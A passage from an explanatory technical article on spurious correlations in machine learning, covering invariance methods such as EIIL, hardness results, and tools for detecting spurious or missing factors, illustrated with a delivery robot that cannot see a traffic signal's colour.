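| Less than 10% | More than 90% | 85% | Fails, although ordinary training does well |

When few answers are flipped, shape predicts them better than colour does, so the reference model learns shape and EIIL trains the new model not to rely on it. The method therefore fails on cleaner data. When Creager and colleagues supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level, which confirms that the reference model caused the failure.

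Lin and colleagues produced the same failure without changing the strength of either feature. They built the second dataset from their example, in which colour is the needed feature and shape is the spurious one. In both tests, the spurious feature matched the answer only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape needed | Test accuracy, colour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
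| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true groups | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the needed feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL relied on shape in both tests, as expected when the pooled training data follow the same distribution. Only the method given the true groups did well in both.

In another simulation by Lin and colleagues, the needed feature predicted the answer 90% of the time, and the strength of the spurious feature changed over time. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test conditions.

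| Average agreement of the spurious feature | Ordinary training | EIIL | ZIN, using time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% |
| About 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% |
| About 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% |

EIIL did much worse than ordinary training when the needed feature was stronger than the spurious one, and better when the spurious feature was at least as strong. An engineer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether EIIL will help.

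Lin and colleagues trace the risk to EIIL's freedom to assign each example to a group separately, which lets the groups depend on the answer itself. At the extreme, one group could contain every "wait" and the other every "cross". The group alone would then identify the answer, so even a needed feature would look unstable, which violates ZIN's first condition.

EIIL has also worked on more realistic images, in a dataset called Waterbirds. Its images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. EIIL raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that was given the true groups. It worked best when the reference model was trained for only one pass through the data. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because a network learns easy features, such as the background, early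 in training.

Stopping early therefore relies on the spurious feature being easier to learn, which isn't always the case. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the CelebA photographs, hair colour, the needed feature, is easier to learn than gender, the spurious one. A reference model stopped early might well learn hair colour, and EIIL would then mark that feature as unstable.

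A validation set with group labels can help choose the reference model, but the method then relies on labels that people supplied. Creager and colleagues did this for toxic comment detection. The selected reference model gave the same output for every comment, so the inferred groups were the toxic and non-toxic comments. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, but this gain is hardly evidence that EIIL discovered the spurious correlation.

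### When the data identify the answer but the search is too hard

Even when groups determine which features are needed, finding them may take too long. A program can test every subset for stability, but 10 features have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that no algorithmic shortcut is likely to work in every case. In their setting, an algorithm has to decide whether any set of features gives the same useful linear prediction rule in only two groups. They assume that it knows the exact statistical relations between the features and the answer.

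The logic puzzle 3SAT can be translated into the problem of finding stable features. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A fast algorithm for finding stable features would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture. Even when the data determine which features are needed, finding them remains hard, and so does estimating the prediction rule with reasonable accuracy.

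In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (June 2026) proved a separate result about learning from samples. They assume that in some prediction problems, the answer depends on a hidden combination of a few features that exhaustive search can find from a manageable amount of data, but no fast algorithm can. Related problems in computer science make this assumption plausible, but the researchers don't claim that it follows from them. They then add a spurious feature whose link to the answer differs between groups. If the assumption holds, exhaustive search can recover the combination from this dataset, but no fast algorithm can recover it even approximately, including when there are only two groups.

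The added spurious feature is easy to spot because its correlation with the answer changes from group to group. Finding the needed combination is hard, but the theorem assumes this. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that needed features can be hard to recover than that spurious ones can be hard to detect. In the problem Gu and colleagues study, the hard part is the search for stability. Both results concern worst cases, and neither shows that a typical robot dataset is this difficult.

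Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much data is necessary when computing time is unlimited. The critical number of examples per group is

n\* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E| × γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number that are needed, |E| is the number of groups, and γ measures how much the spurious features differ between groups once the needed ones are known. Well below n\*, no method can reliably find the needed features, and well above it, some method can.

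The γ² matters most in practice. If 1,000 recordings per group are enough at one value of γ, groups half as different need 4,000, and groups a tenth as different need 100,000. When γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. Doubling the number of groups halves the recordings needed per group but leaves the total unchanged, so many similar groups cannot replace a few that differ substantially. The formula assumes linear relations and normally distributed data. It also assumes more groups than spurious dimensions, so that the differences between groups can reveal all of those dimensions.

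In simulations with 20 features, four of them needed, exhaustive search took up to 27 times less data than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of needed features the program found, from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, ten times as much data raised that share from 70% to 100%.

More varied groups also raised IRM's worst-group accuracy on coloured digits, from 61% to 84%. But ordinary training, which ignores the groups, improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. Much of the gain probably came from the data, which made the shortcut less useful for any method.

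Zhou and colleagues identify several easier cases, including data where the correlation with the answer changes visibly between groups for spurious features but not for needed ones. They suggest measuring each feature's correlation with the answer in every group and subtracting the lowest value from the highest. For the two teams at the crossing, the weather's correlation is 0.8 and 0.4, a range of 0.4, while the signal's is 0.6 in both, a range of 0. The check is fast, but it tests each feature separately, so it would miss a needed factor like colour in the two-ball task.

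### What remains possible

The impossibility result applies to a learner that receives only pooled inputs and answers and makes no assumptions about them. Engineers usually have more to work with, and practical search tools must use some of it.

They can intervene by showing an expert both versions of a scene from a counterfactual test and asking what the robot should do in each. The expert's answers, which the pooled recordings don't contain, help break the 80% tie.

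Records of where the data came from can also help determine what a person should label next. In active learning, a model selects unlabelled examples for a person to label, usually those about which it is least certain. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues point out that this selection can fail when the model relies on a spurious feature. A model that relies on the background may be confident that a waterbird pictured over land is a landbird, and so never select the examples that would correct it.

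Their remedy averages the model's uncertainty over each source, such as a camera, region or hospital, and requests labels from the source where the average is highest. The person labelling supplies only the right answer and doesn't have to name the spurious feature. In a test with coloured digits, one of four sources reversed the usual link between colour and answer. The table shows the average number of labels needed to reach 70% accuracy in the worst group, and the number needed to reach 90% accuracy at the worst of five hospitals in a task of detecting cancer in tissue images.

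| How the method chooses examples | Digits, 70% in the worst group | Tissue images, 90% at the worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| From the most uncertain source | 106 | 66 |
| Equally from every source | 360 | 464 |
| Best method that ignores sources | 629 | 322 |
| At random | Not reached | Not reached |

Sources are only a rough guide to the groups that matter. Photographs from Portugal and Spain may show the same link between birds and backgrounds, so labelling both adds little. When Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data within each source, the method's advantage shrank. The hospital data have no labels for spurious features, so good accuracy at every hospital doesn't prove that the model has stopped using one. All five hospitals could share a misleading cue that comparing them would not expose.

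## Methods that search for spurious factors automatically

Recordings alone aren't enough to determine which factors are spurious, so every search method also uses other information. This may come from another trained model, the agent's own gradients or actions, trial runs, people, or measures of where a model's predictions are unreliable. Most of these methods find that a model uses a factor or is likely to make mistakes in some situation, but someone still has to decide whether the factor is spurious.

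The mislabelled signal at the crossing is a good test case. An engineer labelled signal colour as lighting, so invariance training removed it from the delivery robot's representation. The robot now uses the weather instead, waiting in the rain and crossing when it is dry. A useful method would draw attention to the colour. A method that found only the rain would be less helpful, because an engineer who then removed the rain as well would leave the robot with almost no information for deciding when to cross.

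### Captions from other models

*Spelunka* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for models that rank images by how well they match a written query. The tool needs the ranking model, a query and a set of unlabeled images.

1. One model writes a caption for each image, and a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, such as "smiling" or "white background".
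2. The program merges terms with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television".
3. It ranks the images and compares how often each term occurs among the top-ranked images with how often it occurs in the whole set.

In one test, the researchers converted a random half of a set of television photographs to greyscale and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 images was greyscale, and Spelunka identified "black-and-white" as the strongest association. In another, they checked 15 associations from one collection of face photographs in a second collection, and 14 had the same direction in both.

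Mistakes in the captions need not reverse the result. Suppose the captioning model mentions greyness in 80% of the grey images and wrongly in 10% of the others. The expected measured difference is then (0.8 − 0.1) times the true one, so a true difference of −50 percentage points appears as −35. This assumes that the captioning model makes mistakes at the same rates among the top-ranked images as elsewhere, which may be false if it has learned the same associations as the ranking model.

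The researchers also tested how well the 16 strongest terms predicted which images the model would rank in the top 5%. The average score over six queries was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the terms describe well what the model ranks highly, but this doesn't make them spurious, since "ring" is a good reason to rank a photograph under "jewellery". Parent and colleagues acknowledge that the tool measures only frequency and can't replace human judgement.

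They did not test agents, but an engineer could rank crossing images by how strongly the robot prefers to wait. Suppose half the images show a red signal and half show rain, independently. For a robot that uses the signal, red lights would be about 50 percentage points more common at the top of the ranking. For the colour-blind robot, rain would be about 50 points more common there, and red lights would be no more common. The tool reports large differences, so it would report the rain but not the red lights, and the engineer would have to look up the figure for red lights.

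That difference is no longer zero if the images still link rain with red. If 90% of the rainy images show a red signal, a robot that looks only at the rain will have red lights in 90% of its top images. The 40-point difference would make the robot seem to see colour.

### The model's own gradients

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search for spurious factors inside an image classifier without retraining it. They need held-out images with the correct class labels, but no labels for the spurious factor.

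1. For each class, they cut small patches from the images that the classifier assigns to it. They then split the network's internal activity on these patches into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts, which can only add to one another. A person can see what a concept represents by looking at the patches that activate it most.
2. They collect the classifier's mistakes. For the class "waterbird", these are the waterbirds it missed and the landbirds it called waterbirds.
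3. For each mistake, they use the gradient to adjust the internal activity towards the correct answer, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. They record which concepts this adjustment switches on or off.

A missed waterbird still has the body of a waterbird, so it is more likely to lack the usual background. If the adjustment tends to add "sea" to missed waterbirds and remove it from landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, "sea" is probably a shortcut. A concept's score is the average of these two rates. If the rates for "sea" are 80% and 60% respectively, its score is 0.7, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55.

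They then suppressed the flagged concepts while the classifier ran. For comparison, they suppressed the same number of concepts at random. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset | Before | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

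On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts were clearly backgrounds, such as vegetation and open water. On CelebA, none correlated strongly with gender, the annotated spurious factor. They showed features such as hair, lips and eye make-up, probably because small patches can't capture a factor that is spread across the whole face. On the digits, suppression made the results worse, and the researchers suspect that removing the colour also removed information about shape. Methods that use group labels and retrain at least part of the network reach 81% to 93% on the first two datasets, although the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network.

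The threshold can also flag concepts that are not spurious. In classifiers trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to the answer, the method flagged one or two concepts on average. Suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one set of held-out images and to 75.5% with another.

Unlike Spelunka, this method labels some concepts as spurious, but it relies on the assumption that the spurious cue causes most mistakes, either because the cue is absent when the classifier misses a class or because it is present when the classifier wrongly chooses that class. If glare often washed out the red light at the crossing, a robot that relied on the light would fail to stop because the light wasn't visible. The adjustment would then add "red light", and the method could flag as spurious the factor that the robot needs. In the test case, the internal activity no longer contains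 colour, so no concept can represent it. The method might find wet pavement if the held-out images include red signals in dry weather and green ones in rain, where the robot makes mistakes.

### The agent's own actions

An agent can learn about factors by acting and watching what changes. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) gives the example of a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Someone who presses one switch and compares the result with doing nothing can separate the two properties without knowing their names.

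Their method, ACF, receives images, the actions taken and the images that followed. One of the actions must be to do nothing. ACF learns a representation made of separate numbers, and trains it to tell the effects of each action from what would have happened anyway. The key quantity is

probability of the next state after the action / probability of the next state after doing nothing.

If the delivery robot presses its headlight switch, the headlights are on a moment later with probability 0.99. If it does nothing, the probability is 0.01. The signal turns green in that moment with probability 0.1 either way. The ratio of the probability of "headlights on, signal green" with the press to its probability without is (0.99 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1) = 99. The signal's probability cancels out, so a representation trained on this comparison learns about the headlights and nothing about the signal.

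The researchers prove that the learned numbers match the true factors, apart from their order and individual scales, if every factor responds to some action, each action's learned effect is confined to one number, and some technical conditions hold. They only conjecture that training produces such confined effects.

In simulated worlds, ACF and other methods were scored on how well each number they learned matched one true factor, with 1 being a perfect match. In an empty grid, ACF scored 0.996 and the next-best method 0.982. In a world of four rooms, where the effect of moving depends on which way the agent faces, ACF scored 0.79 and the next-best method 0.15. In a taxi game, ACF scored 0.64 and the next-best method 0.53. Planning in the taxi game worked better with ACF's representation than with any other learned one, but less well than with one designed by hand.

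ACF scored 0.49 on DoorKey, the hardest world, in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door. The door's position changes between episodes, but the agent can't move it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues note that the agent must see where the door is, but that nothing in ACF leads it to encode the position as a separate number.

The signal is in the same situation as the door. Other parts of ACF's training may keep the signal's colour somewhere in the representation, but the method won't single it out. ACF doesn't classify factors as spurious or needed, so an engineer who treated every factor it failed to separate as spurious would discard the signal, the siren and the weather.

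### Trial runs with parts of the image switched off

An engineer can also hide parts of what the agent observes and see whether it still succeeds. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this in simulation with a two-armed robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places during training, and the researchers removed them for the main test.

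The Causal-ACT method has two stages. During training, it switches each image feature on or off at random and gives the policy a mask showing which ones are on, so that one policy learns to act on many different subsets of features. In the second stage, it runs the robot 50 times with different masks and records the reward. A linear model then estimates how much each feature contributes to the reward, and the robot uses the mask with the highest predicted reward.

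| Policy | Success with the six cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT, chosen mask | 96% | 82% |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | Not reported | 48% |
| Ordinary training with varied extra cubes | Not reported | 91% |

Training with a random mask already did much better than ordinary training, so part of the benefit comes from training with missing features, and the rest comes from searching for the mask. Recording demonstrations with one to six extra cubes in varied places and colours worked even better, but it requires new data and someone who suspects that the cubes are a spurious factor.

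The chosen mask is not a reliable list of causes, because 50 rewards can't determine the separate contribution of each of the image's 153,600 features. Chen and colleagues say that trying every mask is impossible and that they need a more efficient search. They also prove that features may influence one another without making the rule from observation to action ambiguous. This relaxes a requirement of earlier work, but it doesn't show that the search finds the right features.

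This is the first method so far that uses the outcomes of actions to judge whether a factor is needed. At the crossing, masks that hide the signal's colour would lead to lower rewards, as long as the trial runs included red signals on dry days and the reward penalised violations. In the test case, invariance training has already removed the colour, so the robot would do badly with every mask. The engineer could infer that something is missing, but not what. The trials would have to take place in a simulator, because it would be unsafe for a robot to cross a street with random parts of its vision switched off.

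CUPID, which scores demonstrations by their effect on success, also learns from trial runs. But it outputs a list of demonstrations, and a person has to work out what the harmful ones have in common.

### Corrections and demonstrations from people

A person watching a robot may notice a mistake at once without knowing its cause. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of human feedback to identify where an agent is likely to go wrong. Their example is a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. If its representation has no feature for an ambulance, the car can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without.

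They call an agent's representation of a situation a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations with that representation. One correction at a red signal is therefore enough to show that the colour-blind robot's view of the kerb is a blind spot, but a hundred crossings without a correction don't prove that it isn't one, since the signal may have been green every time.

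The method uses either expert demonstrations or corrections made while the agent acts. It estimates how reliable the feedback is, combines the labels for each situation, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations that nobody has checked. This assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. For example, the robot can't see the signal's colour, but it may see the pole.

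The researchers tested the method on two simple games, with a program in place of the person. In a version of *catcher*, some fruit was bad, but the agent had no feature for the type of fruit. In *FlappyBird*, the agent steers a bird between pipes. Flying high near copper pipes is dangerous, but the agent can't see what the pipes are made of. The agent asked for help wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot. The table shows results for *FlappyBird* when the feedback treated only the more serious mistakes as unacceptable.

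| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of the time it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| Blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| The same, after review of the agent's differing choices | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

The review in the fourth row removed false alarms but left the agent worse off than if it had never asked. An expert flies low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations don't show what happens to an agent that flies high. Corrections are more informative here because they cover the agent's own mistakes.

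For the delivery robot, this method would mark crossings with signals as places to ask for help. It wouldn't identify the colour, so the robot would ask on green as well as on red.

A later method, presented in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), aims to identify the missing factor. It starts from a list of all relevant features and the right action in every situation, then calculates how well different combinations of carelessness and features the agent doesn't see would explain the agent's behaviour.

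Suppose the delivery robot crosses at three red signals in a row. If it sees colour but makes a mistake 10% of the time, the chance of this is 0.1³ = 0.001. If it takes every signal for green and has the same error rate, the chance is 0.9³ = 0.729. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, colour-blindness is now 729 times as likely as colour vision.

The researchers tested this on an agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't tell the colours apart. After 100 observed actions, the method assigned 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent saw the object's position but not its colour. In a second test, people cooked dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. The method identified exactly these two as the confused ingredients about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. About 24% of actions were mistakes,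 most of them unrelated to salt or sugar.

The method had difficulty distinguishing blindness from carelessness. It estimated that the colour-blind agent made random moves 40% of the time, but the true rate was 10%. When the researchers instead fixed the assumed rate near zero and observed a more careless agent, the method attributed the extra mistakes to additional blind spots that the agent did not have.

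In the test case, this method would identify signal colour only if the observer's list included it as a separate feature. An observer who also treated it as part of the lighting might conclude that the robot can't see the lighting. The engineer would still need a probe to tell whether the information is missing or unused.

### Edits to the scene

A correction can have several explanations. If someone pulls a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the arm moves away from both, and the robot can't tell which one mattered. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person change the scene instead of the robot's motion. The person replays the motion in virtual or augmented reality and moves an object, or changes one of its properties, until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the edited object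 can explain why it became acceptable.

The robot learns a cost from these edits by training a network on the series of scenes, ordered from unacceptable to acceptable, to produce a score that falls along the series. In the test with the laptop and the cup, only the laptop mattered. All the models tested gave a high cost to the area around both objects when they were trained on corrections to the robot's motion. With edits that moved the laptop away, the version that described each object by its relation to the gripper learned a cost close to the true one. Versions that had to learn these relations made the area to avoid too wide, and an earlier method that lacked enough information about the scene couldn't link the cost to the laptop.

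In a third test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The earlier method's input did not include whether the cup was open, so it learned the same cost for open and closed cups. An edit can therefore teach a model about a factor only if the model's input contains that factor. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the system.

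At the crossing, a person could replay a dry crossing on green and change only the signal to red, which would make the motion unacceptable. Changing only the weather to rain would leave it acceptable. The two edits show that acceptability depends on the signal rather than the weather, even if the recordings always paired red with rain. But the person must think of editing the signal, so this method is better for deciding between suspected factors than for finding them.

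### Signals of poor coverage

The last kind of information comes from a world model's uncertainty. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, study models that generate video of what will happen after an agent's actions. Such a model can produce convincing video that departs from what would really happen. For example, it may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one in its training data. It may also ignore the action and show the same plausible future whatever the agent does. Hansen and Wang test for this second fault by shuffling the actions among examples and checking whether the prediction error changes.

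They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and developed three warning signals, none of which needs labels:

- **Round trip:** turn the predicted representation into an image, convert the image back, and measure how far the result has moved.
- **Instability:** measure how much the prediction shifts as the model refines it from random noise.
- **Disagreement:** start from several different samples of noise and measure how much the predictions differ.

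Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divide each by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, higher signals correlated with larger prediction errors. The signals can also guide data collection. The program simulates possible action sequences in the world model, has the agent carry out the one with the highest signal, and trains the model on the real outcome. With as few as 50 recordings collected this way, the model adapted to environments it had never seen and did almost as well as it did with data collected by people.

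These signals detect what is rare, whether or not it is spurious. If every red light in the recordings came with rain and the model could see colour, a red light in dry weather would be unfamiliar, and the signals might lead someone to record one. That would break the correlation even if no one had identified it.

They would probably fail in the test case. If the encoder gives red and green the same representation, a dry red signal looks the same as a dry green one, which is familiar. The round trip also shows no error, because the model draws a green signal and converts it back to the same representation. The model's predictions about whether cars will come might still conflict, since that depends on the colour, but an engineer could easily mistake this for ordinary unpredictability. The conflict would look suspicious only if many new recordings failed to reduce it.

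Hansen and Wang conclude that these failures are essentially a problem of data coverage. This conclusion doesn't extend to the mislabelled signal, because their encoder learns to reproduce whole images and isn't trained on labels that would lead it to discard anything.

### Which methods would notice the mislabelled signal

The table compares the methods on the test case, in which the representation no longer contains the signal's colour.

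| Method | Tested on | What it reports | Would it notice the colour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelunka | Image-ranking models | Terms that are too common or too rare in the top ranks | Only if someone checks for red lights |
| Gradient probes | Image classifiers | Concepts that mistakes seem to depend on | No, but it might find the rain |
| ACF | Representations for agents in simulated worlds | Factors the agent can control | No |
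| Causal-ACT | Simulated robot | Features that help the robot succeed | Only that something is missing |
| Blind-spot map | Agents in two simple games | Situations where the agent needs help | It would mark the crossing, not the colour |
| Inferring unseen features | A simulated agent and people | Features the agent seems not to see | Yes, if colour is on the list |
| Environment edits | Cost learning for a robot arm | Objects and properties that matter | Yes, if someone edits the signal |
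| Coverage signals | World models | Situations where predictions are unreliable | Probably not |

The two methods tested on ranking models and classifiers look for factors the model uses, so they are better suited to finding shortcuts than needed factors that the model ignores. The methods that can detect the missing colour all need either someone who knows when the robot should stop or a reward that contains this knowledge.

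### Letting a search propose and a test decide

An engineer can use the cheaper methods to collect suspects and reserve interventions and expert time for deciding between them.

1. **Collect suspects from several sources.** Captions can supply names for visible things, gradient probes can supply image patches, and corrections show where the robot actually fails. For a world model, coverage signals add unfamiliar situations. A search through many terms will produce false alarms. If 200 terms have no real association and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, about ten will do so.

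2. **Add every needed factor to the suspects.** A factor that the robot ignores may produce no warning at all, so the list of needed factors has to go into the tests whatever the search finds.

3. **Change one factor and ask two questions.** The engineer runs a counterfactual test and records whether the robot's action changes. Someone who knows the task decides separately whether it should, preferably before seeing what the robot did.

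| | The action should change | The action should not change |
|---|---|---|
| **It changes** | The robot responds to a needed factor | The robot is using a shortcut |
| **It does not change** | The robot is blind to a needed factor | The robot correctly ignores the factor in this scene |

4. **Find the cause before repairing anything.** For a shortcut, the engineer checks which factors vary together in the data. For blindness, a probe helps to show whether the information is missing or unused, and the factor labels may explain why.

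In the test case, captions and corrections might first suggest that rain is a spurious factor. The engineer takes a rainy scene with a red signal and removes the rain. The robot changes from waiting to crossing, although the expert says it should still wait, so the robot was using rain as a shortcut. If the engineer only trained the robot to ignore rain, it would still not see the signal.

The engineer also takes a dry scene and changes the signal from green to red, because signal colour is on the list of needed factors. The robot crosses both times, and the expert says it should have waited for the red signal. Good probes can't find the colour in the representation, so the engineer checks the factor labels and finds signal colour listed under lighting. The engineer corrects the label, retrains the encoder and records red signals on dry days, then runs the search again, because a robot that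 can no longer rely on rain may have found another shortcut.
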